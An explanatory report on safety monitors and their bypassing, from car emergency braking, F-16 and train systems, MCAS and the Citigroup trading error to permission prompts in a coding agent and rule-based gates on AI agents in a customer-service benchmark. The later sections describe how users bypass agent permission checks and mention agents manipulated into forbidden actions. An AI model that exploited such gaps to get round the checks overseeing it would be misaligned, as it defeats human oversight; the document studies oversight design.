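| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
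| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because people seldom report the others.

The carmakers supplied the data and helped direct the analysis, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found much the same. It studied more than 160,000 crashes and, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, found that front crash prevention cut rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, with medium and heavy trucks by 38%, and with motorcycles by 41%.

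The braking rule is similar for cars and pedestrians, so the large gap between them probably comes from how often the system can detect the hazard in time to stop. The back of a car is big, made of metal and usually moving in the same direction as the vehicle behind it. A pedestrian is small, may be in the dark, and can step into the road when an approaching car no longer has room to stop.

In a rough comparison, lane systems that also steer had a clear effect, while those that only warn the driver did not. But the intervals overlap, and trucks show a different pattern. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) compares crashes per mile at 62 trucking companies. Trucks with only a collision warning had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds, and trucks with automatic brakes had 12% fewer, than trucks with neither. Professional drivers may respond to warnings better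 than other people do, or the companies that bought each system may have differed in other ways.

### How the studies allow for mileage and for careful drivers

Cars that spend more time on the road have more crashes, so researchers can't simply compare crash counts. PARTS uses quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a group of cars drives from how often they have one type of crash, in this case being hit from behind. That mostly depends on the driver behind, so it should happen about equally often per mile to cars with and without automatic brakes.

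PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) contains counts that show how this works. Cars with automatic brakes hit the vehicle ahead 6,104 times, and other drivers hit them from behind 25,925 times. For cars without the brakes, the numbers were 5,213 and 10,502. The estimated reduction is

1 − (6,104 / 25,925) ÷ (5,213 / 10,502) ≈ 0.53

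That is 53% before adjustment and 48% after adjustment for model year, state, calendar year and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet.

The same study then checked its indirect method against actual mileage, taken from dealer visits and from data that the cars transmitted. The cars with automatic brakes had driven 66.8 billion miles and the others 23.7 billion. Cars with the brakes crashed into the vehicle ahead once every 10.9 million miles, compared with once every 4.5 million for those without. The adjusted reduction was 50%, close to the 48% from the indirect method. The mileage data covered only two models per manufacturer, but the agreement makes it unlikely that the 48% is an artifact of the indirect method.

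Neither method fully separates the effect of automatic brakes from the effect of careful driving. Cautious people may be more likely to buy a car with automatic brakes, and they hit fewer cars anyway. The control crashes don't correct for this, because cautious drivers get hit from behind about as often as careless ones. In the main study, PARTS adjusts for what the police recorded about each driver, including age, gender, alcohol or drugs, and distraction, but it has no data on how fast or how aggressively people usually drive. Careful driving could therefore explain some of the 49% reduction. It seems unlikely to explain most of it, because careful driving should prevent other crashes too, and the estimated reductions in crashes where a car leaves the road are only about a tenth as large.

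New cars present a different difficulty because nearly all of them have automatic emergency braking, which leaves few cars without it for comparison. They also crash less for other reasons. PARTS therefore measured how crash rates changed across model years up to 2019 among cars without the system, and subtracted the same trend from the results for later cars. This assumes the trend stayed linear on a logarithmic scale after 2019. With this correction, MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) gives an effect of 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023.

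The PARTS data also record only whether a car left the factory with the brakes, not whether they were on. If 5% of drivers had switched them off, a 49.1% average reduction would mean a reduction of about 52% for everyone else. The average is more useful to a regulator than a measure of how well a working brake performs, because it includes the effect of whatever drivers did to the system.

When the driver is at fault, the most relevant question is whether automatic braking helps people who aren't paying attention. PARTS tested whether the effect of braking varied with each recorded factor, and found that it was smaller for older drivers, male drivers, full-size pickups and fleet vehicles, and in bad weather and darkness. It doesn't report a different effect for distracted drivers. This is consistent with a monitor that responds only to distance and speed, but the evidence is weak because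 police often can't tell whether a driver was distracted.

PARTS's newest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for conditions in which automatic brakes may be less effective. In 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the one ahead, cars with automatic brakes turned up more often than expected among older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. The last two findings have plausible physical explanations. A car on ice needs several times the distance to stop, so brakes that come on at the usual moment come on too late, and on a curve the object straight ahead may not be in the car's lane. But the study measures only which cars were in the crashes, and PARTS says it is not a direct test of effectiveness.

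### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS*. The page describes the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the company developed with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

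The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path meets the ground, the system waits until the last moment when a recovery would still work. The calculation is much like the one for the warehouse robot, but uses height instead of distance. The system then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, and gets control back once the aircraft is at a safe altitude. The system doesn't have to recognise objects in images, so it is much closer to a pure rule than a car's pedestrian braking is.

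The system has to wait because it has no direct information about what the pilot intends. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and at 3,000 m a dive that will end in a successful attack looks the same as one that will end in a crash. The two become easier to tell apart as the aircraft descends, because an alert pilot will pull up and an unconscious one will not. By the last instant, nearly every pilot who meant to pull up has done so. Few pilots would have kept using a system that interrupted their attacks. The developers required it first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions.

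The Air Force began fitting an automatic ground collision avoidance system to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first save came that autumn, when the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive "at the very last possible second". In another case, a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system started the recovery, and the student came round in time to help complete it.

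Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because the counts were made at different times. Both may be out of date, since part of Lockheed Martin's text was written before the system reached the F-35 in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, but gives no newer count.

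Counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened, and the organisations that count the saves also built the system. Still, the evidence is stronger than a dozen cases would normally provide. If a recording shows an unconscious pilot diving towards the ground a moment before the automatic recovery, there is little doubt that the plane would have crashed. With cars, nobody can identify a particular crash that automatic braking prevented, and researchers need data on hundreds of thousands of crashes to estimate how many it prevented.

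AFRL says that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Combined with Lockheed Martin's 75%, this would cover just under three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, but the 98% is the developer's estimate, not a measured result. The system does not address engine failures, and a separate program handles collisions between aircraft. It also depends on GPS and a terrain database, as AFRL notes, so an error in either will make it recover the aircraft at the wrong moment or not at all. According to Asia Times, older F-16s with analogue flight controls had to wait for a separate version.

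The pilot can also override the system, which preserves the pilot's authority in situations the designers did not foresee. The override reduces protection only slightly, because an unconscious pilot can't use it.

### Trains that brake before a red signal

Positive train control applies the same idea to railways. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, its speed and the limits ahead, and calculates where braking must begin. It warns the engineer who drives the train, and applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't respond. A train can't swerve as a car can, so braking early doesn't rule out another way to avoid a crash. The US Congress made the system compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a commuter train whose engineer was texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Railroads finished installing it on about 57,500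 miles of route at the end of 2020.

The law requires the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone without permission, and trains running through a switch in the wrong position. These accidents usually involve a human mistake and a hazard the railway already has on record. The system does not stop a train for a car stuck on a level crossing or a person walking on the tracks. It also would not have prevented the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which began with an overheated wheel bearing.

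A 2015 accident in Philadelphia shows how a rule can fail to cover the mistake that causes a crash. A northbound Amtrak train entered a curve at 106 mph, more than twice the limit of 50, and eight people died. An older automatic speed control protected the curve only for trains coming from the other direction, which approached it at up to 110 mph. Northbound trains had a limit of 80 mph before the curve, and at 80 a train would have stayed on the rails, so nobody had thought they needed the protection. That reasoning assumed engineers would keep to the limit, but this one had probably lost track of where he was and accelerated past it.

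The usual case for positive train control rests on investigations like that one. The National Transportation Safety Board has counted more than 150 accidents since 1969, with more than 300 deaths, that the system could have prevented. This count is a judgement about what the system would have done, made before most railways had it. A simple before-and-after comparison can't add much quickly because these accidents are rare, at about three a year by the Board's count, and those that kill many people are rarer still. Even if the system had no effect, there would be about a 5% chance of a year without any accidents of this kind. The comparison is also complicated because railways switched the system on line by line over several years, ending in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced passenger numbers.

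Whether a monitor saves more than it costs also seems to depend on how often people make the mistake it guards against. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the rules, it estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. According to Air Combat Command, Mapes, whose research persuaded the Air Force to install the F-16's system, calculated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 in aircraft. Both figures are forecasts, and they count different things.

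### Braking for nothing

A monitor that can brake without the driver's permission will sometimes do so when there is no hazard. Drivers call this "phantom" braking, which CarExpert mentions as a known fault in some models. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after more than 250 complaints that the emergency brakes had come on with nothing in the way, and it later widened the investigation. Complaints don't show how often phantom braking happens, because many drivers never file one and some misremember a justified stop as a false alarm.

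The main danger of a needless stop is that another vehicle hits the car from behind. PARTS's mileage study checked this indirectly by counting such crashes. Cars with automatic brakes were struck from behind 6% less often per mile than cars without them, with a confidence interval of 1% to 10%. When the analysis treats each vehicle separately, the interval widens to between a 3% increase and a 14% reduction. Either way, needless braking can't be causing a large increase in these crashes across the models studied, unless some other advantage of the cars with automatic brakes is hiding it. It could still be a serious problem in one model.

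The harm from a sudden stop also depends on the car behind. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) looks at junctions with red light cameras, which prevent dangerous side-on crashes but cause more rear-end crashes because more drivers stop abruptly. IIHS expects this side effect to shrink as more cars have automatic brakes. Phantom stops should also cause fewer rear-end crashes as that happens.

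Before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, Uber had disabled its test car's emergency braking during self-driving to avoid needless stops. This was a bypass, like those in the next section.

### Do protected drivers take more risks?

People may offset a safety improvement by behaving less carefully, which researchers call risk compensation. The best-known evidence comes from a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking in a hard stop, but those taxis had no fewer accidents than the others. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers, without knowing which type of taxi they were in, found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively.

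The same doesn't seem to have happened with automatic emergency brakes. The 50% reduction in crashes per mile already includes the effect of any change in how people drive. If the brakes alone would have prevented 60% of these crashes, but drivers responded by getting into 25% more dangerous situations, crashes would still have fallen by 50% (0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5). So drivers may have taken more risks, but they haven't cancelled the benefit, at least in this type of crash, unless those who have the brakes were far more careful than other drivers to begin with.

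Drivers could instead be taking their extra risks elsewhere, for example by speeding on empty roads. Counts of all accidents test this better. The trucks with automatic brakes had 12% fewer crashes overall. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer property damage claims for cars whose only safety feature of this kind was automatic braking. We would expect a fall of about 13% if rear-end crashes made up roughly a quarter of the claims, the brakes halved those crashes, and nothing else changed.

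One possible reason for the difference from the taxis is that drivers notice anti-lock brakes more often than automatic emergency brakes. A driver feels anti-lock brakes at every hard stop on a wet road and soon learns what they allow. Without automatic emergency brakes, the cars in the mileage study hit the vehicle ahead once in 4.5 million miles, so many drivers will never experience an automatic stop that prevents a crash, and they have little opportunity to learn to rely on the system. Systems that steer and keep the distance continuously are different because they give the driver evidence every minute that nothing will go wrong. The Tesla driver who touched the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes was relying on such a system.

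If this explanation is right, a gate that blocks one command a year should cause less carelessness among engineers than one that corrects them every day. The evidence from vehicles is only suggestive, and the Munich taxi results don't measure how software engineers behave.

### MCAS, a rule that overruled pilots who were right

Boeing's MCAS software acted like a safety monitor, though it was not one in the strict sense. It compared a sensor reading with a limit and then moved a control without the pilots' approval. Boeing added it so that the 737 MAX would handle like earlier 737s. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high.

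The reading was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again. Five seconds after each correction ended, the software pushed the nose down again because the reading was still too high. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed over the controls, and the aircraft soon crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The night before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the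 tail, and landed safely.

By March 2019, pilots had been told about the switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them when a sensor failed shortly after take-off, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

MCAS followed its rule correctly given its input. The pilots had better information, because they could see the horizon and their other instruments, but the rule did not use that information. MCAS lacked informational independence because it relied on a single sensor that could fail. It also repeated its action without limit, which turned a small error into a large one.

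Boeing's revised version of MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. These limits make the system less powerful, which is safer when a sensor reading is wrong.

The F-16's system also overrules pilots, and it could also act on a wrong position or map. Its mistakes would be less dangerous than a needless push from MCAS, which took an airliner full of people down when it was a few thousand feet above the surface. A needless recovery in an F-16 spoils an attack, but it takes the aircraft away from the ground. Designers of a monitor therefore have to consider what its action does when there is no hazard, as well as how often it will act by mistake.

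### What would carry over to an AI agent

The monitors that worked measure things closely tied to the harm, such as how near a car is to another and how fast it is approaching, or how low an aircraft is and how fast it is descending. A gate can measure some of an agent's actions almost as directly, for example by counting the records a command would delete. But it has no similarly direct way to measure whether a legal citation is real or a customer file is going to the wrong person.

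The vehicle monitors also prevent outcomes that people agree are bad. No pilot wants to hit the ground, so a rule against it never conflicts with a legitimate flight as long as it acts late enough, whereas engineers sometimes have good reason to delete a production database. Nor do the vehicle monitors have to stop someone who is looking for a way around the rule, as an employee who means harm would. Their success is therefore good evidence about slips and lapses of attention, but almost no evidence about deliberate misuse.

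A gate that blocks an action needlessly usually does little damage, though it can if it interrupts something like a half-finished migration. Its mistakes are therefore more like an unnecessary pull-up by the F-16's collision-avoidance system than like MCAS wrongly pushing a plane's nose down.

The F-16 system's approach of waiting before it intervenes is harder to apply to deletion commands. Waiting helps in the F-16 because every second of descent makes it clearer that the pilot isn't going to pull up, whereas a deletion command gives no more information at the last instant than when it arrives. Railway's 48-hour window therefore helps only if somebody checks the deletion during that time, or if the provider takes the data offline at once and watches what happens. If the company's live website keeps trying to read a volume that is due for deletion, the deletion was probably a mistake, and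 a fixed rule could cancel it.

AI agents also have no equivalent of the PARTS mileage data, but a cloud provider with thousands of customers already has the command logs. It could turn on a new gate for a randomly chosen half of its customers first, then compare the number of restored backups and of complaints about blocked commands in each half. Random assignment would avoid a bias that the car studies had to adjust for, since careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with safety features.

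## What happens when the operator can override or switch off the monitor?

The crash statistics for automatic brakes combine drivers who left the system on with drivers who turned it off, so they can't show how much harm results from disabling it. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, better illustrates the risk. The person supervising a self-driving test car was looking at her phone, and the company running the test had disabled the emergency brakes that might have braked for her.

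### A distracted supervisor and a disabled brake

Uber was testing its own automated driving system in a modified Volvo, with a human operator in the driver's seat who had to take over in an emergency. According to the federal investigators' report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. Uber's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept switching between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

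Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but no alert sounded when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. A rough calculation suggests that braking as hard as the software allowed from the start of the pause would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. That assumes the brakes reached full force at once, but Uber's software also limited how abruptly they could come on.

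The operator had looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak management of the risk as a contributing factor. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber banned phones in the cars but rarely checked the videos of its operators, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

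The Volvo had its own monitor, an automatic emergency brake called City Safety that can also detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was on whenever a person drove the car, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took over. In the formula for a gate's remaining harm, the bypass rate b was therefore 100% while Uber's system was driving and the person in the seat only had to watch.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for disabling City Safety. Its radar used the same frequencies as the radar in Uber's system, so each might misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for which command took priority if both systems tried to brake. Worry about false alarms, which could cause needless stops, explains a separate decision to put a one-second pause in Uber's own software.

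Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, in 20 runs that varied the woman's speed and angle. With no reaction from the driver, the system warned 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

These results are probably optimistic. Volvo ran the simulation of its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could handle pedestrians, and the system could slow it by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would have left it travelling at about 15 mph. Pedestrian braking also had only a small effect in the PARTS data, though this woman had been in view for several seconds before the crash. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre,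 repeated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with City Safety on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars, agreed with Volvo on which system's brake command would take priority, and removed the one-second pause. It reported no increase in false alarms, though at a lower top speed of 25 mph. The conflict between the two systems was real, but engineers could resolve it once Uber decided this was necessary.

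This crash is the well-documented case that bears most directly on whether a monitor helps when operators are at fault. The woman in the driver's seat stopped watching the road, and her employer had switched off City Safety, which didn't depend on her attention. Both were operators, and the employer's failure made hers much more dangerous. But this is only one crash, the evidence for what City Safety would have done comes from a simulation and a test track, and the system, like other pedestrian braking, is only partly rule-based.

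### A $58 million order that became $444 billion

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage made a typing error that triggered some safeguards the trader could dismiss and others the trader could not. The event therefore shows the effects of both kinds.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. As the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains, the trader typed 58 million into the field for quantity instead of the field for value, and so created an order for 58 million units of a share index that stood at about $7,684. The basket came to $444 billion. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two British regulators that fined the bank.)

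The trader did check the total. But a data feed was down, and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1, so the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of them were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader overrode with a single button before clicking "OK" on a final confirmation that showed a remaining total of about $196 billion. The orders went to an algorithm that would sell the shares in small portions over the rest of the day.

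| Safeguard | Could the trader dismiss it? | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on the size of each share order | No | 58 orders, $248 billion |
| 646 soft warnings | Yes, all with one click | Nothing |
| Final confirmation showing the total | Yes | Nothing |
| Entry checks in the trading system (missing data, closed markets) | No | 7 orders, $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once selling had begun | No, only a monitoring desk could release the orders | 242 orders, $163 billion |

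The automatic controls stopped $418 billion of the basket, or 94%, while the warnings stopped none of it. The trader noticed a strange position in a separate risk system and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after it went in. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European indices dropped briefly during those minutes, one by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and regulators fined it about £62 million.

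The people whose job was to watch for such errors didn't catch this one. The team that normally monitored the algorithm was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's software filtered out nearly all the suspension alerts, and that team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled.

The contrast between blocks and warnings is slightly weaker than it looks in the table. One click dismissed all 646 warnings, so together they gave only one chance to catch the error. Similar warnings may also have prevented smaller mistakes on other days, but those would not appear in an investigation of this error.

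The hard limits also had a gap. They applied only to individual share orders, at $2 billion each, and the London desk had no hard limit on a whole basket. The bank's New York desk had had one since 2013. London got a $4 billion basket limit eleven days after the trade. That limit would have blocked the entire order, but it would not stop a more ordinary error, such as typing $580 million instead of $58 million, which would trigger only a soft warning.

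### How a bank's limits wore away

According to the PRA notice, people at Citigroup repeatedly weakened controls in the four years before the trade, without meaning any harm. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage. In March 2020, staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. On the day of the mistaken order, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%.

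On another system, traders changed the limit on the size of a quote about 985 times in just over a year without the approval that bank policy required. They didn't know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so most were probably harmless, but no one was checking. The bank's auditors had also reported in 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft warnings were appropriate. That November, after a small loss on the same desk, a trader said they had closed a pop-up because it appeared frequently.

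A 2021 incident at a bank shows that a monitor can be switched off by accident. Staff disabled one control because another system already performed the same check, but a software bug disabled several others along with it, including one against duplicate orders. Four months later, the bank's software began generating about 600 orders a second for a single share, and it had produced more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The team monitoring the algorithm received no notification because the control that would have sent one was off.

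### Doctors who dismiss nine alerts in ten

The trader was wrong to dismiss the warnings, but people who override a monitor are often right. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software alerts doctors when a drug could interact with another one the patient takes. Doctors can usually override these alerts. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports override rates of up to 90%, and links them to poor visual design, inconsistent drug databases and alerts with little clinical relevance. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

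Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. In a third of the Saudi overrides, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to monitor the patient as the alert recommended, and in another 27% it was a plan to adjust the dose as recommended. If those doctors did what they said, the alerts worked, even though the overrides count as failures in the statistic. But a doctor in a hurry can pick any reason from a list, so the stated reason doesn't prove that the doctor monitored the patient or adjusted the dose.

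In a study published in 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reviewed patients' records for a sample of medication alerts in American outpatient clinics and judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. The share ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies. The sample covered many kinds of alert, so the average may not hold for drug interactions. The range matters more than the average because it means that a hospital could safely silence some rules and should probably make others impossible to override. Identifying which rules requires reading patients' records, because the override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

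Clinicians seem to override alerts much less often when the alerts contain something they don't already know. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with an earlier prescription for such a painkiller. The study's counts imply a rate of about 4% (37 of 949 alerts) for everyone else.

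A likely explanation is that clinicians discount a warning about a drug that the patient has already taken without trouble. Doctors in the Saudi hospital often gave that reason too. Like the pilots of the 737 MAX, clinicians have information that the rule doesn't use. The two kinds of alert differ too much for the gap between 37% and 92% to measure the benefit of a narrower rule. But the difference within the painkiller alerts suggests that the rule would work better if it checked the patient's history before interrupting.

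### Infusion pumps without their limits

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a steady rate. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* explains that a "smart" pump also contains a library of drugs with a safe dose range for each, and alerts the nurse if the programmed dose falls outside that range. Hospitals can make a limit soft, meaning the nurse can override it, or hard, meaning the nurse can't. A nurse can also skip the library and enter a plain rate in millilitres per hour, and then no dose limit applies. This bypasses the monitor more completely than overriding an alert, because a nurse who overrides an alert has at least had the chance to read it.

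The limits do catch serious mistakes. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a two-year study in an adult intensive care unit that credited the pumps with preventing 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most dangerous. But the limits only work on infusions that go through the library. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* summarises a 2018 study of several hospitals in which staff used smart pumps nearly every time, but in 11.7% of observed cases had not used the pump or its library as they should. After a safety programme, the figure was 11.4%. Wrong-rate errors fell from 5.1% to 2.2% over the same period, though the fall at most sites was not statistically significant. The programme may have made nurses more careful about the numbers they entered, but it did not increase the share of infusions checked against the limits.

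In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) compare how consistently hospitals use the drug library, with 95% of infusions as the dividing line. They work for Baxter, which makes such pumps, and their data cover 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. If every institution had used the library for exactly 95% of its infusions, nearly 700,000 infusions would have run without a dose limit.

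### Coding agents that no longer ask

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, without asking. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom because a Python program can delete files or start any other program. If all three percentages refer to the same group, only about 1.5% of users had written a rule narrow enough to meaningfully limit the agent. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses the permission checks entirely.

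These figures come from the company itself, which published them to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with a learned classifier, so it had a reason to show that prompts work badly. The figures also don't separate reckless bypasses from sensible ones. Bypassing the prompts risks little on a disposable machine with no passwords for live systems, but it is far more dangerous if the engineer's agent holds a token for the production database.

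Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they evidently do read some of the requests. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a repeated request to run the same tests.

Approving every prompt can be a reasonable habit. Suppose the engineer's agent issues 20,000 harmless commands and ten harmful ones a year, and the gate asks for confirmation of every harmful command and one in 20 harmless ones. The engineer would get 1,010 prompts a year, or about four per working day. Approving them all without reading would be right 99% of the time, but would let through all ten harmful commands. If the gate asked about only one in 1,000 harmless commands, there would be 30 prompts a year, a third of them for harmful commands, and each would be worth reading.

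### What makes people bypass a monitor, and what helps

One common reason operators override or switch off a monitor is that it blocks them falsely, as with the interaction alerts, and each false block is more disruptive under time pressure. An accurate monitor can also be unsuited to the task. City Safety did not work alongside Uber's radars, and a machinist who has to watch the cutting tool while setting up a lathe can't do so with the guard closed.

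A survey published in 2006 by the federation of German accident insurers estimated that about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines had been defeated, either permanently or occasionally. The figure is old and comes from questionnaires, not inspections, so it is a rough guide at best. HSE's smaller British study of interlocks also suggests that tampering is common.

Engineers who design machines have learned to ask why a worker would bypass a guard before they try to make it harder to bypass. They list every task, including cleaning and setting up, and ask whether a worker can do it with the guard working and whether it would be quicker or easier without it. If a worker would be strongly tempted to bypass the guard, they can add a special mode for that task. In a typical set-up mode, the machine runs with the guard open, but only slowly and only while the worker holds down a button.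 This gives the worker less protection than a closed guard, but the worker no longer has a reason to disable the remaining safeguards.

The engineer with a midnight migration needs an equivalent mode. The gate could allow bulk deletion in one named database for two hours, after which the ordinary rule returns automatically. A mistaken command against any other database would still fail. By contrast, Citigroup's loosened price control applied to every share and had no end date.

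Designers can also remove false blocks before a monitor goes into use. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a neonatal intensive care unit that tested its pumps' dosing limits on cases drawn from its own medication error reports before putting the pumps into use. The paper describes the results as promising for reducing alert fatigue, but a test before launch can't show how nurses will respond. A company could test a gate in the same way by running it on last year's command logs and counting how many legitimate commands it would have blocked.

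An absolute block causes the least resentment when legitimate actions never come close to triggering it. No trader will ever need to sell a $444 billion basket, so a hard limit can be set far below that without blocking legitimate trades. After the trade, Citigroup also cut its hard limit on single share orders from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower limit catches smaller errors but is more likely to block a genuine order, and then somebody will ask for an exception. There may be no equivalent limit for deleting a production database, because the legitimate command and the disastrous one can be identical.

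Claude Code's new default, auto mode, still lets users bypass some safeguards but makes them do so more deliberately. It suspends any permission rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. These rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. For some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, the user can't simply approve the request and has to switch modes or run the command by hand. Which actions are treated this way depends largely on the learned classifier, but a rule-based gate could use the same arrangement. The published figures on bypassing predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default, so they don't show whether the change has made bypassing less common.

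An interlock is a better remedy when somebody turns the gate off at midnight and forgets to turn it back on. The gate could send a signal every few seconds while it is running, and the agent would have access to the database only while the signal continued. If the engineer or a software bug switched the gate off, the agent would lose its access, and somebody would find out the next morning because the work had stopped.

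## What have tests of rule-based checks on AI agents found?

Researchers have mostly tested gates on simulated customer service. The usual benchmark, τ²-bench, gives an agent a company's written policy, a database and tools for changing it, while a second language model plays the customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. In these tests, gates reliably stop the actions their rules forbid, and they often raise the agent's success rate too. But the fault in these tests nearly always lies with the agent or an outsider who manipulates it, so they provide only indirect evidence about how gates work when operators are at fault.

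### Four gates at a simulated airline

Reddy and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the tools don't enforce the written policy. They ran the model five times on each of 50 tasks, and it succeeded in 29.6% of the 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so someone reading the transcript would have had no warning.

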